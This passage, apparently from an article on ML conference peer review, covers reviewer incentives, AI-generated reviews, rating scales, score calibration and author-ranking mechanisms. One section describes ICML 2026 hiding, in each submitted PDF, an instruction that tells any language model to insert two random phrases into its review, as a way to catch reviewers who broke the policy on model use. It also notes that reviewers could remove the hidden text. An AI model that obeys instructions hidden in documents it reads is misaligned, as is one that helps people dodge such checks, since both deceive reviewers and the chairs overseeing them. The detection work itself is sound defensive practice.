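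Kim and colleagues therefore want conferences to release each review in two parts. Authors would first see the summary, strengths and questions, and would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper and how constructive the questions were. Only then would they see the weaknesses and the score, and they couldn't change their ratings afterward. Area chairs would see the ratings for the paper they were handling and each reviewer's average across all the papers they reviewed, which one angry author couldn't change much.

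Reviewers whose ratings put them in the top 10% or 30% would earn a badge on their public profiles. Kim and colleagues also suggest a reviewer impact score, modelled on citation measures for authors, that would credit reviewers for the later influence of the papers they reviewed.

Kim and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal. Reviewers might pad the first part of a review with praise, so Kim and colleagues suggest a length limit. Fewer people might agree to review if authors will grade them, and area chairs would have to do the extra monitoring. Sceptics also doubt that reviews are getting worse, since authors with bad reviews complain more than those with good ones. Kim and colleagues reply that there is no good evidence that quality is holding up either, and they recommend starting with a large survey and a workshop trial.

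Their scheme has authors rate reviewers before the discussion begins, so the ratings don't cover replies to rebuttals. A reviewer could earn a badge for a perceptive summary and then ignore the rebuttal. Rating reviewers at the end would cover their replies, but it would also let authors take revenge for low scores, which the two-part release is meant to prevent.

Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 proposal by Sculley and others to pay reviewers up to $1,000 each, depending on how area chairs grade their work. The money would come from submission fees, ticket prices and sponsors. At the maximum rate, paying ICLR 2026's 18,054 reviewers would have cost about $18 million. Other researchers have suggested paying in tokens, with authors judging review quality. Kim and colleagues think the practical and ethical risks of both approaches outweigh the benefits.

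Smaller rewards already exist. Ten of the 14 major AI conferences that Kim and colleagues examined name their best reviewers publicly, but only four gave them anything of material value, usually free registration. ICML planned such a reward for its top 10% of reviewers in 2024 but had to give it to fewer because it lacked the money. For 2026, it promised free registration to the top 25% (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). These rewards are for all of a reviewer's work, so a chair could count answering authors towards them.

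### Reviews that no person wrote

A reviewer can also only appear to take part, by having a language model write the review. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported on an analysis that classed 21% of ICLR 2026's reviews as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. The same kind of test had labelled nearly all reviews from the 2022 conference as human. If the 21% is right, about 16,000 reviews had no human author. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects blatant examples, including a reviewer who pasted in the model's answer along with its opening remarks to the user.

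Models have improved a great deal since Kim and colleagues called AI-written reviews superficial in 2025, so such a review may be accurate. But if the reviewer hasn't read the paper, a rebuttal can't correct their understanding of it, and they have no view of their own to revise. They can paste the rebuttal into the same model and post its reply, which would count as participation in figures like those at the start of this section. Requiring an acknowledgement or written justification wouldn't expose this either.

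ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models in 2026 as long as they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. When complaints mounted in November 2025, ICLR announced that reviewers who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, would face consequences, including rejection of their own papers. The chairs' retrospective describes a milder response, in which they ran two AI-text detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-written. Area chairs could weigh this when judging a review's quality, and the conference excludes people who repeatedly write poor reviews from future reviewing. The chairs explained that detectors make mistakes, and that they didn't want to punish reviewers who had made sound judgments and only used a model to help with the writing.

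ICML 2026 could be stricter because it had asked reviewers to promise to follow one of two policies on language models. One banned them, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the second policy was assigned the first. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chairs checked whether reviewers complied. They hid an instruction in each submitted PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of a person using both by accident was negligible.

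The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. The chairs deleted them and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewer was one of the 506. They estimated the probability that even one review was wrongly flagged at 0.0001.

ICML's 1% and ICLR's 21% are compatible because they were measured differently. ICML counted only reviewers who had promised not to use a model, and caught only those who carelessly pasted in the file and copied out the answer. The hidden-text trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and reviewers who looked for the text could remove it. ICLR's figure covers every reviewer and depends on software that guesses from writing style whether a model wrote the review. The true share of reviews written without a human reading the paper is unknown at both conferences.

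Kim and colleagues suggest a way to deter AI-written reviews without a detector. The conference would generate its own AI review of each paper and show it only to the authors, who could compare it with the reviews they received and report any suspicious resemblance. However, a reviewer who uses a different model or prompt might escape notice, and authors would have a motive to report any harsh review.

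Enforcement also causes some non-response. Agarwal and colleagues warned area chairs that reviewers whose papers ICML had just rejected as a penalty might stop responding, and that some papers would need new reviewers. These reviewers no longer have a submission at stake, but the authors whose papers they were reviewing are still waiting for replies.

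## What is lost when reviewers can choose only four or six scores?

Reviewers who read a rebuttal still have to choose one of the ratings on the form, and ICLR 2027 gives them four. A short scale is simple to use, but it gives many papers exactly the same mean, so choosing between those papers has to depend on something other than the scores.

Conferences change their scales often:

| Conference | Ratings on the form | Levels |
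|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2020 | 1, 3, 6, 8 | 4 |
| ICLR 2022–2025 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 6 |
| ICLR 2026 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 |
| ICLR 2027 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| ICML 2025 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| ICML 2026 | 1 to 6 | 6 |

NeurIPS and ICML define each score in a sentence or two. According to NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), a 5 is for a technically solid paper with high impact on at least one sub-area of AI. A 4 is for a solid paper with more reasons to accept than to reject, and a 3 is for one with more reasons to reject. ICML adopted similar definitions for 2026, except that a 3 means the paper needs revision before others can build on it. In 2025, ICML defined the middle scores by how sure the reviewer was, so a weak accept meant the reviewer leaned towards acceptance but the paper "could also be rejected".

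Both conferences ask reviewers to use 3 and 4 sparingly, presumably so that they commit themselves. Reviewers who comply have only four scores, 1, 2, 5 and 6, with a gap around the acceptance line. Without such a request, reviewers favor the middle of the scale. At ICLR 2025, six in ten first-round ratings were a 5 or a 6, the two marginal ratings on that conference's scale.

ICLR's chairs have not explained their last two changes to the score scale in the obvious places. Their retrospective on the 2026 round and their September post about the 2027 submission rules don't mention the new scale. The reviewer guides for ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2026 explain how to structure a review but leave the ratings to the review form. One guess is that the chairs found the evenly spaced scores of 2026 easier to defend than a scale that went from 5 to 6 to 8.

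### What renumbering did

ICLR kept six score levels in 2026 but renumbered the bottom three, so that 1, 3 and 5 became 0, 2 and 4. The renumbering and a difference in timing account for the drop in Paper Copilot's average score, from 5.12 in 2025 to 4.21 in 2026. The 2025 average includes the increases after rebuttals, while the 2026 average doesn't, because of that year's score reset. The first-round average in 2025 was 4.78, by Arbuzov and colleagues' count, and 68% of the ratings behind it were a 1, 3 or 5. Taking one point off each of those gives an average of 4.10, so the 2026 reviewers were, if anything, slightly more generous.

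Renumbering can also change which paper ranks higher. Suppose that one paper has an enthusiastic reviewer and three who lean towards rejection, and another has three who lean towards acceptance and one who leans towards rejection:

| | 2025 ratings | Mean | 2026 ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enthusiast | 8, 5, 5, 5 | 5.75 | 8, 4, 4, 4 | 5.0 |
| Three mild supporters | 6, 6, 6, 5 | 5.75 | 6, 6, 6, 4 | 5.5 |

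The two papers tie on the old numbers, but the one with three mild supporters wins by half a point on the new ones, even though the reviewers' opinions are the same. Anyone who averages ratings is deciding, intentionally or not, how much one reviewer's enthusiasm counts against mild approval from several.

The old scale's odd spacing had the advantage of allowing more distinct mean scores. Four reviewers choosing from 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 can produce 33 different means, compared with 21 on the evenly spaced scale of 2026. Three reviewers choosing from the four ratings of 2027 can produce only ten, and nearly all papers receive one of the lowest six or seven.

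### Three reviews on four levels

Most ICLR 2027 papers had exactly three reviews when the data were collected in early November. Three ratings from 1 to 4 give a total from 3 to 12, and the mean is a third of that total. The table below shows how often each result should occur. The shares were calculated here for a paper with three reviews, using the review noise and the cut points between ratings that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the ICLR 2027 data.

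| Mean | Ratings that produce it | Share of papers | Outcome if ICLR accepts 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 or lower | 1, 2, 2, for example | 31% | Rejected |
| 2.00 | 2, 2, 2 or 1, 2, 3 or 1, 1, 4 | 30% | Rejected |
| 2.33 | 2, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 3 or 1, 2, 4 | 23% | Some accepted, some rejected |
| 2.67 or higher | 2, 3, 3, for example | 16% | Accepted |

More than half of the papers have a mean rating of 2.00 or 2.33 because reviewers favored a rating of 2. The fitted cut points imply that 57% of all ratings were a 2, 22% a 3, 19% a 1 and fewer than 2% a 4.

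In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, which also includes papers with more or fewer than three reviews, 17% of papers have a mean score above 2.33 and 21% have a mean of exactly 2.33. A conference that accepts 32% of papers would take everything above 2.33 and fill the remaining 15 percentage points from the papers tied at 2.33. It would accept about 71% of the tied papers, but their mean scores can't determine which ones. If the conference accepted only 27%, it would take 10 of the 21 points, slightly less than half. The cutoff stays at 2.33 for any acceptance rate between about 17% and 38%.

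The real ratings cluster in the same way. Of the 36,469 papers with exactly three reviews, 8,557 (23.5%) had a mean rating of 2.33. Reviewers gave 7,667 of these two 2s and a 3.

Replacing the mean with a better formula can break few of these ties. The formula could treat ratings of 1, 3, 3 differently from 2, 2, 3, but nine in ten of the tied papers have identical ratings, and no formula can separate those. When Arbuzov and colleagues ranked papers by the model's best estimate of their quality, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% rose only from 58.5% to 58.7%.

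At the real conference, score increases during the discussion will break some of the ties at the acceptance cutoff, and perhaps raise the cutoff itself. Area chairs will choose among the papers still tied by reading the reviews, which should work better than the simulation's random choice. But with ten possible mean scores for tens of thousands of papers, many papers will be tied wherever the cutoff falls.

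### What one step is worth

A paper with three 2s has a mean of 2.00, and the simulated conference rejects it. If one reviewer raises their score to 3, the paper ties with other papers at 2.33 and its chance of acceptance rises from zero to 71%. If a second reviewer does the same, the mean becomes 2.67 and the conference accepts it.

Such papers are common, so a large share of decisions depends on a one-level difference in one reviewer's rating. By the shares in the table above, if one randomly chosen reviewer of a three-review paper raised their rating by one level and all other papers stayed the same, the paper would go from rejection to acceptance in about 28% of cases. Lowering one rating by one level would change acceptance to rejection in about 19% of cases.

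Two reviewers of the same paper often differ by one level. In the fitted model, they choose different ratings 55% of the time.

Some of those differences come from how reviewers combine their views on particular aspects of a paper into one number. Two reviewers might agree on a paper's ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution but give different overall ratings because one cares more about contribution. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) measured how much this matters at ICLR 2026. They estimated how reviewers as a group combine the three ratings into an overall one, assuming only that a higher rating on one aspect never lowers the overall rating. Contribution had by far the largest effect. They then compared each reviewer's overall rating with the one predicted from the group's way of combining ratings.

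Under a simplified model of the decision process, removing these individual differences would change nearly 16% of ICLR 2026 decisions. Those decisions weren't necessarily wrong, since a reviewer who rates a paper highly on all three aspects and still recommends rejection may have found a problem that none of the three covers. But the figure does show that many papers were close enough to the line for a small change in the ratings to matter.

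### How much of the accepted list the scale costs

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who made no errors and used the four ratings on the ICLR 2027 scale in the same proportions as real reviewers. The accepted list still contained only 77.5% of the papers that belonged on it.

Reviewers who make no errors all give a paper the same rating. With the fitted cut points, the best 23.6% of papers get a 3 or a 4, and all of these belong in the top 32%. The conference has to fill the remaining 8.4 percentage points from the 57.5% of papers that got a 2. The papers that belong in those places have the same rating as the others, so a random choice finds about 15% of them, or 1.2 points. The list therefore has 23.6 + 1.2 = 24.8 of the 32 points it should have, or 77.5%.

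The problem in this example is where reviewers draw the line between a 2 and a 3, since the number of ratings hardly matters when reviewers make no mistakes. If they gave a 3 or a 4 to exactly the top 32%, a form with two options would be enough to select the right papers. A conference could try to align that line with its acceptance cutoff by telling reviewers roughly what share of papers it expects to accept. NeurIPS instead tells reviewers that they needn't match its acceptance rate, which is sensible because a reviewer with three papers may well have three bad ones.

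Reviewers' errors matter more than the coarseness of the scale. In a simulation of ICLR 2027, where reviewers choose among four ratings, 58.5% of the accepted papers belong on the list. With a continuous scale, the share would be 61.7%, or 3.2 percentage points higher.

The other useful comparison is with the previous year. The simulated accepted list got 5.4 points worse between ICLR 2026 and ICLR 2027. To see how much of that came from the scale, Arbuzov and colleagues rebuilt the 2026 conference and changed one feature at a time:

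| Simulated conference | Accepted papers that belong |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 as it was | 63.8% |
| With the review noise of 2027 | 63.1% |
| With the noise and the four ratings of 2027 | 60.9% |
| With the noise and the number of reviews of 2027 | 60.0% |
| ICLR 2027 as it was | 58.4% |

The greater noise accounts for only 0.7 points. Introducing the four ratings while papers still have as many reviews as in 2026 lowers the figure by 2.2 points (from 63.1% to 60.9%). Introducing them after the number of reviews has fallen lowers it by 1.6 points (from 60.0% to 58.4%). Neither order is more correct, so the new scale accounts for 1.6 to 2.2 points, and fewer reviews per paper explain the remainder. The simulated list has about 12,900 places, so the new scale put between 200 and 290 papers on it in place of better ones that the old scale would have chosen.

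That is a modest loss. It is also an avoidable one, since a longer list of ratings costs reviewers nothing.

The estimate by Arbuzov and colleagues lets the cut points differ from year to year, but it assumes that reviewers form the same opinions whichever form they fill in. Merging the ratings of earlier years hardly changed their noise estimates, but that test can't show how reviewers behave when a form offers only four ratings, because the reviewers in that data had six. With only four, reviewers might think harder about which side of the line a paper belongs on, or they might give a 2 to everything they don't feel strongly about.

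ICLR 2020 is the closest precedent, with four ratings and, apparently, about three reviews per paper. Arbuzov and colleagues cite two studies of that round. Tran and colleagues compared the conferences from 2017 to 2020 and found that in 2020 reviewers agreed least and an accepted paper was least likely to be accepted a second time. Huang found that nearly a quarter of the 2020 papers received identical scores from all their reviewers, compared with 5% to 13% in other years. The share at ICLR 2027 was similar, at 23.7%.

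When reviewers have few ratings to choose from, low agreement can occur alongside many unanimous papers, because many reviewers pick the same popular rating whatever the paper is like. Arbuzov and colleagues' noise estimate, which corrects for the coarseness of the ratings, was 1.28 for the final scores in 2020, within the range of 1.1 to 1.7 that they found for 2018 to 2025. This suggests that the 2020 reviewers' opinions were about as informative as those in other years, and that the form recorded less of that information. But this is one year of data, and ICLR didn't vary the scale as an experiment.

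### The reviewer who is half convinced

Authors who receive "thank you, I will keep my score" often suspect that the scale kept the reviewer from raising it. On the form ICLR used until 2025, the next score above 6 was 8, so a reviewer who had given a 6 and decided after the rebuttal that the paper deserved a 7 could not give that score.

Whether wide gaps between ratings hold scores down depends on how reviewers round. Suppose their private opinions are spread evenly, they always pick the nearest rating, and a rebuttal raises every opinion by half a point. If ratings are two points apart, a quarter of the reviewers cross the midpoint to the next rating, and each raises their score by two points. If ratings are one point apart, half of them cross, and each raises their score by one point. The average score rises by half a point in both cases.

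If reviewers round faithfully, a coarse scale makes the effect of rebuttals more uneven without reducing the average effect. A few papers gain a lot and most gain nothing, depending on how close the reviewer already was to the next rating. Two equally good rebuttals can then lead to different decisions, and the authors can't see why.

However, reviewers may not round to the nearest available score. A reviewer who has to justify a change to other reviewers and an area chair may want to be fully convinced before calling a marginal paper a clear accept. In that case, opinions that fall between two scores are lost instead of averaging out, and wide gaps between the available scores do hold scores down.

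No study seems to have randomly assigned reviewers to different scales, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Moves from 6 to 8 were the second most common score change at ICLR 2025, so the two-point gap doesn't stop every reviewer from raising a score. In the experiment with the frozen figure, few participants changed their overall score, but the group's average ended up about right, as expected if participants were rounding faithfully. However, most score changes at EMNLP 2025 were half a point, which ICLR's scale doesn't allow.

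ICLR's history doesn't settle whether a larger step across the acceptance threshold makes reviewers more reluctant to raise their scores. The step from just below the threshold to just above it matters most, and it was the smallest on the form until 2025 (5 to 6) but became as large as the others in 2026 (4 to 6). Comparing score changes before and after might have answered the question, but the security incident erased those from 2026. The final scores for ICLR 2027 will give researchers another chance, though the conference also shortened the discussion that year, so a drop in score changes would have at least two possible causes.

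### The case for few levels

Reviewers may not be able to make the distinctions that a fine scale requires. A reviewer who gives a paper 6.4 would probably struggle to explain why it wasn't 6.7, and might give it 6.1 on another day. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review*, give this as the main reason conferences use a handful of ratings, and note that researchers who study questionnaires also recommend a small number of options.

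Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales*, had 149 people rate shops or restaurants they had recently visited, using scales with two to eleven options and one with 101. Scales with two, three or four options did relatively badly on reliability, validity and the ability to tell things apart. Results improved up to about seven options, and people's answers became less repeatable above ten. The best number for peer review could be different, because judging a proof is much harder than rating a restaurant and reviewers' scores are averaged with other people's. But the study supports the six levels of ICLR 2026 more than the four of ICLR 2027.

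A short scale also lets a conference define every score. NeurIPS and ICML can describe each of their six scores in a sentence. On a 100-point scale, reviewers would have to decide for themselves what a 62 means.

The best argument for coarse scales comes from the simulations. When reviewers disagree as much as they do at ICLR, most of the detail in a precise score is noise, and rounding it away does little harm. Moving from the six ratings of 2026 to a continuous scale would have raised the share of accepted papers that belonged there from 63.9% to 65.1%, a gain of only 1.3 points before rounding. Even that gain is probably too high, because the simulated reviewers can report their opinions exactly and real ones can't.

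The argument is weaker with four levels and three reviews. On the ICLR 2027 estimates, the mean ratings of two separate panels of three reviewers correlate at 0.36, compared with 0.42 if reviewers could report their opinions exactly. In the noise model, 2.4 reviews on a continuous scale would give the same correlation of 0.36. The four-level scale therefore loses the equivalent of about 0.6 reviews per paper, or some 25,000 reviews across the conference. A scale with six or seven levels would recover some of that loss, though not all, without requiring more reviews.

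### Asking reviewers to rank their papers

Another way to break ties is to ask reviewers to compare the papers they read. Most reviewers read several, and one who gives two papers a 2 usually knows which they prefer, but the form doesn't record that preference.

A coarse scale hides many of the differences reviewers see between papers. NeurIPS asked its 2016 reviewers to rank the papers they reviewed as well as score them. Liu and colleagues report that more than 30% of pairs of papers scored by the same reviewer were tied. Ties were similarly common across all four criteria, and more common among the top and middling papers, where they do the most harm. Ties should be even more frequent at ICLR 2027, where two unrelated papers would get the same rating about 42% of the time, given how often reviewers used each of the four ratings.

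Ranking takes little extra effort, since the reviewer has already read the papers. ICML collected rankings alongside scores in 2021. Getting area chairs to use the rankings is harder. ICML's area chairs saw each reviewer's ranking with a star in place of any paper that another area chair was handling, so they might learn that paper 134 came below some unnamed paper. They couldn't sort their papers by these rankings, as they can by average score. Some may have studied the rankings carefully and others may have ignored them, so a paper's acceptance could depend on its area chair.

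Liu and colleagues propose using the rankings to adjust the scores instead. They treat each whole-number score as covering a range, so that a 7 could stand for anything from 6.5 to 7.5. If a reviewer gave two papers a 7 but ranked one above the other, their algorithm moves the preferred paper's score up within that range and the other's down. It does this for every review, and the area chair can average and sort the resulting decimal scores as usual. Reviewers can leave out comparisons they find meaningless, such as one between a paper with incomplete experiments and a paper with a narrow topic.

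For example, two made-up papers scored 6, 7, 7 and 7, 6, 7 tie at 6.67, but after the adjustment their averages are 6.39 and 6.71. In a test on reviews from ICLR 2017, the adjusted scores put about 30% fewer pairs of papers in the wrong order than the best alternative method did. The test measures how well the method recovers reviewers' opinions from partial information, not whether area chairs who see the adjusted scores would pick better papers.

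Unlike scores, rankings show only how a paper compares with others in the same reviewer's batch. The last paper in a strong batch may be better than the first in a weak one, and a reviewer with three papers can't know which kind of batch they have. Liu and colleagues limit this problem by letting rankings move a score only within its range, so a ranking can break a tie but can't turn a 2 into a 3. Reviewers who read only one paper have nothing to rank. Reciprocal reviewing also creates an incentive to rank dishonestly, because a reviewer with a paper in the same conference gains a little whenever a competitor drops, and ranking a rival last is less conspicuous than giving it a 1.

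## Can scores be corrected for strict and lenient reviewers?

Researchers use the term miscalibration for reviewers using the same scale in different ways. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (Tan et al., 2021) gives the example of a paper that gets 8 out of 10 from a lenient reviewer and 2 from a strict one. Being strict or lenient changes a reviewer's scores but not how they rank the papers in their batch.

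Suppose paper A deserves a 6 and paper B deserves a 7. A lenient reviewer who adds one point to every score gives A a 7, and a strict reviewer who takes two points off every score gives B a 5. A conference that ranks papers by score then puts A above B, even though B is the better paper.

Suppose both reviewers also read paper C, and the lenient one gives it a 6 and the strict one a 3. The three-point gap measures the difference between their standards. If the conference subtracts 1.5 points from the lenient reviewer's scores and adds 1.5 to the strict reviewer's, A gets 5.5 and B gets 6.5, so B correctly ranks first.

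The correction works only if the two reviewers scored C differently because one is stricter. The reviewer who gave C a 3 may instead have found a mistake in a proof that the other reviewer missed. The correction would then raise B's score because of a flaw in C.

### Estimating how strict someone is

The simplest model of miscalibration adds one term to the noise model used above for ICLR:

*x* = *s* + *b* + *e*

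The new term *b* is the reviewer's offset, which is positive for lenient reviewers and negative for strict ones. Each reviewer's offset is the same for every paper they read. As before, *s* is the paper's quality and *e* is the error.

A conference estimates the offsets by comparing reviewers who read the same papers. Two reviewers with no paper in common can still be compared through a third who shares a paper with each. In practice, a computer estimates all the offsets and paper qualities at once by minimizing the sum of squared errors.

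Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers is difficult because each reviewer reads only a few papers, about four at NeurIPS 2014. In Cortes and Lawrence's breakdown of that year's scores, reviewers' offsets had a variance of 0.24, compared with 1.27 for the error. A typical reviewer was therefore about half a point stricter or more lenient than average on a ten-point scale.

Suppose the chairs estimate a reviewer's offset, meaning how lenient or strict the reviewer is, by comparing the reviewer's score with the average of two co-reviewers on each of four papers. The error variance of each comparison is the reviewer's own error variance (1.27) plus half of a co-reviewer's combined offset and error variance (1.51/2 = 0.76), or 2.03 in total. Averaging over four papers reduces this to 0.51, which is still larger than the variance of the offsets themselves (1.51 − 1.27 = 0.24). Subtracting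 the estimated offset in full would therefore make the scores noisier.

Chairs should subtract only part of a reviewer's apparent offset. With these variances the best fraction is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.51) = 0.32, so if a reviewer looks one point too harsh, the chairs should raise their scores by about a third of a point. This removes about a third of the variance due to strictness. For a paper with three reviews, that helps about as much as adding a sixth of a review. Knowing every offset exactly would help only as much as adding a little more than half a review.

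The correction improves slowly as reviewers take on more papers. ICML aimed for five or six submissions per reviewer in 2026, and with six papers the fraction of offset variance removed rises to 42%. Removing 90% would take about 76 papers per reviewer. Coarse scales also make it harder to tell strict reviewers from lenient ones. At ICLR 2027, more than half of the ratings are a 2, so a reviewer who gave three papers a 2 could be strict, lenient or average.

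A cruder method is to subtract each reviewer's own average from their scores and divide by their standard deviation, so that everyone's scores have the same centre and spread. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) compares this method with the ideal case of known offsets in a simulation with three papers per reviewer. The method wrongly treats every batch of papers as equally good. If a reviewer happens to receive three excellent papers, the adjusted score of one will fall below zero, and the conference will treat it like the worst paper in an ordinary batch.

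Conferences could better estimate how strict each reviewer is by using their scores from earlier years or other conferences, but this can reveal who wrote a review. If a paper's adjusted score is well above its raw score, its authors may suspect that a colleague known for harsh reviews was one of the reviewers.

Reviewers also mostly read papers in their own field, so few papers can be used to compare the standards of different fields. The offset model is therefore least reliable for differences between fields. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences at ICLR, where the same score goes with different acceptance rates in different areas.

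### What NeurIPS did in 2014

NeurIPS had been correcting scores since at least 2002, when John Platt, then an area chair, wrote the first program for it. Lawrence described the 2014 version in a blog post, *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014). That program uses the model above and assumes that quality, offsets and errors each follow a bell curve, so it only has to fit the average score and three variances from about 6,000 reviews. It then calculates the most likely value of each score without the reviewer's offset, and automatically makes smaller corrections for reviewers with few papers.

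The chairs also used the model to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance. They drew 1,000 sets of plausible corrected scores, accepted the top papers in each set, and counted how often each paper got in. This estimate is more useful to an area chair than a corrected score alone, because it shows how uncertain the decision on a borderline paper is. The previous year's organisers had added reviewers' stated confidence to the model, but this didn't improve its predictions of scores held back for testing.

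Area chairs saw both the raw and the corrected scores and could use either, so it is hard to say how many decisions the correction changed. It can't have removed much of the noise, because Cortes and Lawrence estimate that reviewer offsets account for only 9% of the variance in scores. The two committees in that year's consistency experiment also both worked with this system and still often disagreed.

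### Reviewers who are not simply strict or lenient

Reviewers can differ in the spread of their scores as well as the average. Some use the whole scale, and others give nearly everything a middling score. A 3 from the first kind of reviewer may be equivalent to a 4 from the second, and an 8 to a 7. Adding the same amount to all of a reviewer's scores can't correct both, because the 3 would need to go up and the 8 down.

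A common fix is to model each reviewer's score as a straight line, *a* times the paper's quality plus *b*, instead of quality plus an offset. This needs more data. If scores had no random error, one shared paper would be enough to find the difference between two reviewers' offsets, but finding the difference between their lines would take at least two shared papers of different quality. Under the usual assignment, which matches reviewers to papers by expertise, many pairs of reviewers share only one paper. Tan and colleagues show that the assignment pattern affects how well calibration works, so a conference that planned to calibrate could assign papers with this in mind.

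Their method, least square calibration, lets the organisers choose what to assume about how reviewers score. They can assume that each reviewer's score is a linear function of the paper's quality, or only that no reviewer gives a better paper a lower score. The method then finds the paper qualities and scoring rules that fit all the scores with the smallest total squared error. If reviewers do score linearly and without error, and they share enough papers, it recovers the right answer. Looser assumptions allow for more unusual reviewers, but the method must then estimate many more unknowns from the same few scores.

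The weakest assumption in this range is that a reviewer gives better papers higher scores. Many researchers believed that, under this assumption, only each reviewer's ranking of papers was useful. Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah disproved this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018). Their argument is easiest to follow with two papers and two reviewers, where a coin flip decides which reviewer reads which paper.

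Suppose the strict reviewer would give the worse paper a 2 and the better one a 4, and the lenient reviewer would give them a 6 and an 8. If the strict reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 2 and 8, and the better paper scores higher. If they swap papers, the scores are 4 and 6, and the worse paper scores higher. Choosing the paper with the higher score is therefore right half the time, no better than guessing.

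But the gap is larger when the better paper has the higher score (6 points instead of 2). Suppose the organisers choose the higher-scoring paper with a probability of 50% plus 5 percentage points for every point in the gap. They will choose the better paper 80% of the time when it has the higher score and 40% of the time when it has the lower one, or 60% on average. If one reviewer is consistently more lenient, the gap is always larger when the better paper has the higher score, whatever the actual numbers. If neither is, the better paper gets the higher score at least half the time. So this rule beats guessing for any two reviewers who would each put the papers in the right order.

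The result matters more as theory than as practical advice, because the gain can be tiny, the proof relies on a lottery in which the better-scored paper sometimes loses, and most of the noise in conference reviewing comes from reviewers ranking the papers differently.

### Asking the authors instead

All these methods try to get more out of reviewers' scores. In *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed also using information from authors. Many researchers submit several papers to the same conference and presumably know which are better. In Su's Isotonic Mechanism, each author ranks their own papers, and the conference then changes the reviewers' average scores as little as possible to fit the ranking.

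"As little as possible" means the smallest sum of squared changes. If the papers' average scores are *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, listed in the author's order from best to worst, the mechanism finds the adjusted scores *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂ ≥ … ≥ *r*ₙ that minimise

(*y*₁ − *r*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *r*₂)² + … + (*y*ₙ − *r*ₙ)²

Take an author whose papers A, B and C have average scores of 4, 6 and 3.5:

| Author's ranking, best first | Adjusted score of A | Adjusted score of B | Adjusted score of C |
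|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| A, B, C | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| A, C, B | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The first ranking matches the reviewers' scores, so nothing changes. In the second, the author ranks A above B, but the reviewers gave A a 4 and B a 6. Moving both to 5 gives a total squared change of 1² + 1² = 2, while raising A to 6 would give 4. In the third, the author ranks A first, then C, then B, but the reviewers scored C below B. Averaging C and B gives 4.75, which is more than A's 4, so all three have to be averaged.

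The adjusted scores always add up to the same total as the originals (13.5 here), so an author can only move points between their own papers. An author who ranks all their papers as equal leaves the scores unchanged.

### When is it best to tell the truth?

Su proves that an author does best, on average, by ranking their papers honestly if three main conditions hold. The author must know the true order. The errors in the scores must follow the same pattern for all the author's papers. And the author's satisfaction must be the sum of a value for each paper, where each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before (a convex function).

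The last condition matters most, because it means the author would rather have a 6 and a 4 than two 5s. Ranking a weak paper above a strong one usually causes more averaging, which lowers the strong paper's score, so lying tends to hurt the author.

But authors who mainly want to get as many papers accepted as possible don't fit this condition. Suppose the acceptance line is 5 and B is better than A. If the author ranks them honestly, B stays at 6 and A at 4, so only B gets in. If the author ranks A above B, both scores become 5 and both papers get in. This author benefits when a score rises from 4 to 5 but not when it rises from 5 to 6. Authors rank their papers before they see any reviews, so they would have to guess which paper will score higher than it needs to, but experienced authors could often guess well enough to gain.

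Several statisticians and machine learning researchers raised this problem in published discussions of the mechanism, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) agree in *Rejoinder* that the concern is valid. The discussants also pointed out that a senior researcher might favour their own first-author paper, or the paper of a student about to graduate. Authors submit to these conferences several times a year, so they could learn what works by trial and error.

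Authors could also pad their submissions with a careless paper. Honestly ranking it last can raise the scores of their other papers but never lower them. If a real paper scores 5 and the careless one gets a lucky 6, both become 5.5. If the careless one gets a 3, both scores stay the same. The proof that authors do best by ranking their papers honestly doesn't rule this out, because the ranking is honest. Separate rules can discourage padding. Agarwal and colleagues announced that ICML 2026 might reject all the papers of authors who submit many small variations on one theme.

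Su's proof also assumes that each paper has one author, which is rare in machine learning. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, consider three ways of dealing with co-authors:

| Method | What it does | Is honesty still best? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | Applies every author's ranking separately and averages the results for each paper | Not in general |
| Greedy | Uses the longest ranking, sets that author's papers aside, then repeats with the authors and papers that remain | Yes, under certain conditions |
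| Multi-owner | Divides papers into blocks with the same set of authors and averages within each block | Yes, under certain conditions |

The methods that preserve honesty discard information. The greedy method does not use the opinion of a student whose supervisor has a longer list, and the blocks in the multi-owner method are often small because few papers share the same authors.

### Do authors know which of their papers are better?

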